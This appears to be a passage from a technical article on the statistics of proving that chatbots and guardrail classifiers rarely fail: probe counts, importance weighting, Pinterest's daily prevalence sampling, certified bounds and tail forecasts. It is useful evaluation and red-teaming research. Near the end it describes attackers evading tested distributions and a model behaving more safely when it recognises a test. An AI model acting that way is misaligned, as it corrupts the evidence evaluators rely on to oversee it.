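By the rule of three, if none of n random probes produces a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 500 clean probes, the team can therefore say that the chatbot fails on at most 0.6% of requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million clean probes. At the prices paid to label TikTok comments, judging that many replies would cost about $250,000 with people and $3,000 with a language model.

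The team may need even more probes than this. If it wants to allow for one failure, the limit becomes 4.7/n, and the target takes 4.7 million probes. If it allows none, a chatbot that fails once in a million requests would pass only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, the chatbot has to fail no more than about once in 28 million requests. The rule also assumes that the judge catches every harmful reply. If the judge misses 10% of them, the limit rises to 3.3/n.

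Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result supports the claim that an update has halved the rate of harm. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result on the 520 prompts of the AdvBench benchmark is 14 times as likely after a successful update as after one that changed nothing. If the old rate was 0.1%, the probability of a clean result is 77% after a successful update and 59% after one that changed nothing, so a clean result is hardly evidence. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

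A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a benchmark prompt. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate of 0.1% has been halved. An attack that works equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and a team would have to measure the rates for its own attacks on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

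### Estimating error from chosen labels

A team that has used active learning can't reliably estimate the classifier's error rate on the whole pool by counting its mistakes on the replies already labeled. The learner chose those replies because they were hard, so the error rate on them is usually higher than on the whole pool. The estimate can also be too low if the learner never queried a region where the classifier is confidently wrong.

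Importance weighting corrects this if the learner chooses its queries at random with known probabilities. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the learner looks at each item, sets a probability p of querying it, and then flips a coin with that probability. Each label it obtains gets a weight of 1/p. An item with a one in 400 chance of being queried counts 400 times when the learner does query it, so on average it counts once. For T items, the error estimate is

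(1/T) · Σ mᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labeled items and mᵢ is 1 if the classifier is wrong on item i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the team's classifier marks 100,000 of the million replies as borderline and the other 900,000 as clear. The team uses 500 new labels to test the classifier, about half on each group.

| | Borderline | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the pool | 100,000 | 900,000 |
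| Replies the classifier gets wrong | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Chance of a query | 1 in 400 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Labels, on average | 250 | 250 |
| Mistakes found, on average | 50 | 5 |

The classifier is wrong on 55 of the 500 labeled replies, an unweighted error rate of 11%. With weights, the 50 mistakes on borderline replies represent 20,000 mistakes, and the five on clear replies represent 18,000. The weighted estimate is 38,000 mistakes in a million replies, or 3.8%, which is the true error rate.

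The weights remove the bias but can make the estimate unstable. Each mistake among the clear replies adds 0.36 percentage points, so finding seven instead of five would raise the estimate to 4.5%. In this example, the estimate's typical error is about 0.85 points, the same as for 500 labels chosen uniformly at random. If the learner had queried a clear reply with a probability of one in 100,000 and found a mistake, that one label would have added ten points.

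Weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being queried. If a learner always picks the 50 most uncertain comments, their labels can't be used to estimate its error on the others. The method in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* also skips items on which all its surviving candidates make the same prediction. As with A², this doesn't affect the choice between candidates, but any mistakes they share still reach users, so a team that wants to certify the final error has to sample the skipped items too.

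### Daily measurement at Pinterest

The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this kind of weighting to measure how much harmful content its users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year and estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content violating a given policy. An image with 10,000 views therefore counts as much as 10,000 images with one view each.

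Each day the system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε),

where the risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and ε is here a small constant. If two images have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, the system is about 90 times as likely to draw the first, and gives its label about a ninetieth of the weight. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring item some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

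In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items violated the policy and 10,000 items were labeled, using the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Without them, that precision would take about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising the scores to the fourth power concentrated the sample further, so that a fifth of the sampled items violated the policy. But the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

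Pinterest labels the sample with a language model that reads images and text and follows a written policy. Before it starts measuring a policy area, Pinterest checks the model against majority votes of three human reviewers and against labels from policy experts. Afterwards, people recheck a random part of each day's sample. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 F1 points lower than a single trained reviewer, while a majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher.

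When violations are rare, the labeler's false alarms matter more than its misses. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of it but also flags 0.1% of acceptable views. The measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. If the team knows the share of violations caught, r, and the false-alarm rate, f, it can recover the true prevalence as

(measured prevalence − f) / (r − f).

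However, measuring a small f takes many labels. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.01% takes 30,000 human-checked acceptable items with no false alarms among them. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the bias becomes comparable to the changes it wants to detect.

The three policy areas use 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day. The system has an 80% chance of detecting week-to-week relative changes of 5%, 6% and 6.5%, respectively. This precision depends on finding many violations. By Dobi and colleagues' planning formula, detecting a 5% change takes roughly 900 violating items in each day's sample if all items have equal weight. If only one view in a million were harmful, labeling 100,000 items a day would find about one violating item, even with an elevenfold gain from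 the risk scores.

### A calculation that covers a whole region

In 2026, two research groups tried to get guarantees by computation. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They wanted to prove that a classifier catches everything in a region of harmful text, including text nobody has tested it on.

The region is a box around the points that known harmful prompts produce in the classifier. Each point's coordinates are the numbers that the classifier computes for a text just before its final step. The final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A higher total always gives a higher probability, so the lowest probability in the box is at a corner that is easy to calculate.

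For example, suppose the classifier computes two numbers, x and y, and its total is 2x − y. For the known harmful prompts, x ranges from 1 to 3 and y from 0 to 1. The lowest total in the box is 1, at x = 1 and y = 1. If the classifier flags every text with a total above 0.5, it flags every text in the box.

Kezins and colleagues trained guardrail classifiers from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes around 10,000 toxic prompts. No classifier passed, either with one large box or with several smaller ones. Each classifier gave some of the 10,000 prompts a toxicity score of 0.07 or less, and a single missed prompt makes the box containing it fail. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic prompts in an ordinary test, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%.

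Even a box that passed would have covered only part of the harm. The single box for Llama contained 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing. A box can also fail because of a point that no real text produces, and a failing point cannot be turned back into a prompt to check.

A second version replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points, and calculates what share of their probability the classifier flags. At the classifiers' best thresholds, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In the ordinary test, Llama caught all the toxic prompts, BERT 86% and GPT-2 85%. This mismatch suggests that the certified shares depend heavily on how well the distributions fit. Counting how many of the 10,000 prompts each classifier flags would estimate a similar share without assuming the shape of the distribution.

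Lower thresholds raised the certified share to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. But a classifier that flags everything would also reach 100%, and at these thresholds BERT flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83.

The guarantee assumes that the region represents harm. The region's examples were all toxic language, so the guarantee doesn't cover other harms, such as advice on self-harm. The proof covers only the classifier's last step, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a harmful text that the earlier layers place outside the region.

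### Upper and lower bounds for one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact chance of that reply. If a search finds two harmful replies with probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁷, the chance of a harmful reply is at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, whatever other replies exist.

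There are far too many possible replies to check them all, so the search favors beginnings that are likely and produce internal activations typical of harmful replies. Once a partial reply is harmful, the search adds its whole probability to the total and stops extending it. Poor guidance makes the search find fewer harmful replies, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

Nazeri and colleagues calculate the upper bound from sampled replies using the standard Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a limit of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence if none of n replies is harmful. This is slightly higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval divides its 5% risk of error between an upper and a lower limit.

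Each method in the table had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, and the models sampled from their ten most likely next tokens at a standard level of randomness.

| Model and prompt | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, software for breaking into Wi-Fi | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |

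For Phi-4, the upper bound is more than ten trillion times the lower bound. The budget allowed only about a dozen full replies, so sampling more would lower the upper bound. Lowering it to one in a million would still take about 3.7 million replies to this prompt, with none harmful. The search can prove that a model sometimes gives a harmful reply, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to show that such replies are rare.

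Both bounds assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. In these three experiments, the judge was a list of three keywords. A reply counted as harmful if it contained any of them, so a dangerous reply without them counted as harmless. The lower bound also assumes that once a reply is judged harmful, nothing later in it can reverse that verdict. This is always true of a keyword list, but a human reviewer might change their mind after reading that a passage was quoted in a safety warning.

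### Forecasting rare failures from the tail

Jones and colleagues use assumptions about the most dangerous prompts to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing harm in one run, into a score,

−log(−log p),

which rises with p. Statistical theory predicts that for many distributions, the highest scores follow a regular pattern. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest expected score by about the same amount. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

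Suppose a team measures only 1,000 prompts. The worst prompt in a typical set of 100 produces harm once in nine million runs, and the worst of the 1,000 does so once in about 3,000. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 16 to 8. If the scores follow a straight line, −log p halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then one run in 55 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in seven for the worst of 100,000.

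Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their wider range of tests, this figure was 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

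The deployments in these tests had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation. Extending the line to billions of requests assumes that the pattern continues. The method also assumes that test prompts and user prompts come from the same distribution. If a rare kind of request behaves differently from all the others and doesn't appear among the test prompts, it has no effect on the ten scores that determine the line.

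### When users change or attack

If users change, the rule-of-three limit on the failure rate rises by at most a factor of k, as long as no kind of request becomes more than k times as common as it was during the test. For example, if requests about fasting triple in January and no other kind grows faster, a limit of one in a million becomes three in a million. This doesn't cover entirely new kinds of request. If they make up 0.1% of traffic and the chatbot fails on 1% of them, they alone cause ten failures per million requests.

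An attacker can make the mix of requests as different as possible from the one tested. Suppose one prompt always produces a harmful reply but makes up only one in ten million ordinary requests. Three million probes drawn at random from ordinary requests will all miss it 74% of the time. The resulting claim that fewer than one in a million ordinary requests fails is true, but an attacker who finds the prompt and sends only that prompt succeeds every time.

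A bound for a single prompt doesn't help against an attacker who rewords it. An attacker can also keep trying the same prompt. For the Llama model asked about explosives, the lower bound implies that this would take at most about 2.4 million attempts on average to succeed. An attacker can also look for harmful text outside the region that a guardrail certificate covers. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. They suggest updating the forecast with live data during deployment.

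Pinterest's daily samples reflect new behavior because they come from what users saw that day. If people learn to post harmful images that get low risk scores, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation with severely degraded scores, the interval widened by 63%. Harmful images that the language model also mislabels would lower the measured prevalence until human checks revealed the problem.

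Kaur also points out that if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves more safely, the probes are no longer independent, and adding more of them provides little further evidence. Clean results also go out of date with each update. A company that updates its chatbot every month and uses random probing to certify that each version fails at most once in a million queries needs at least three million new probes a month.
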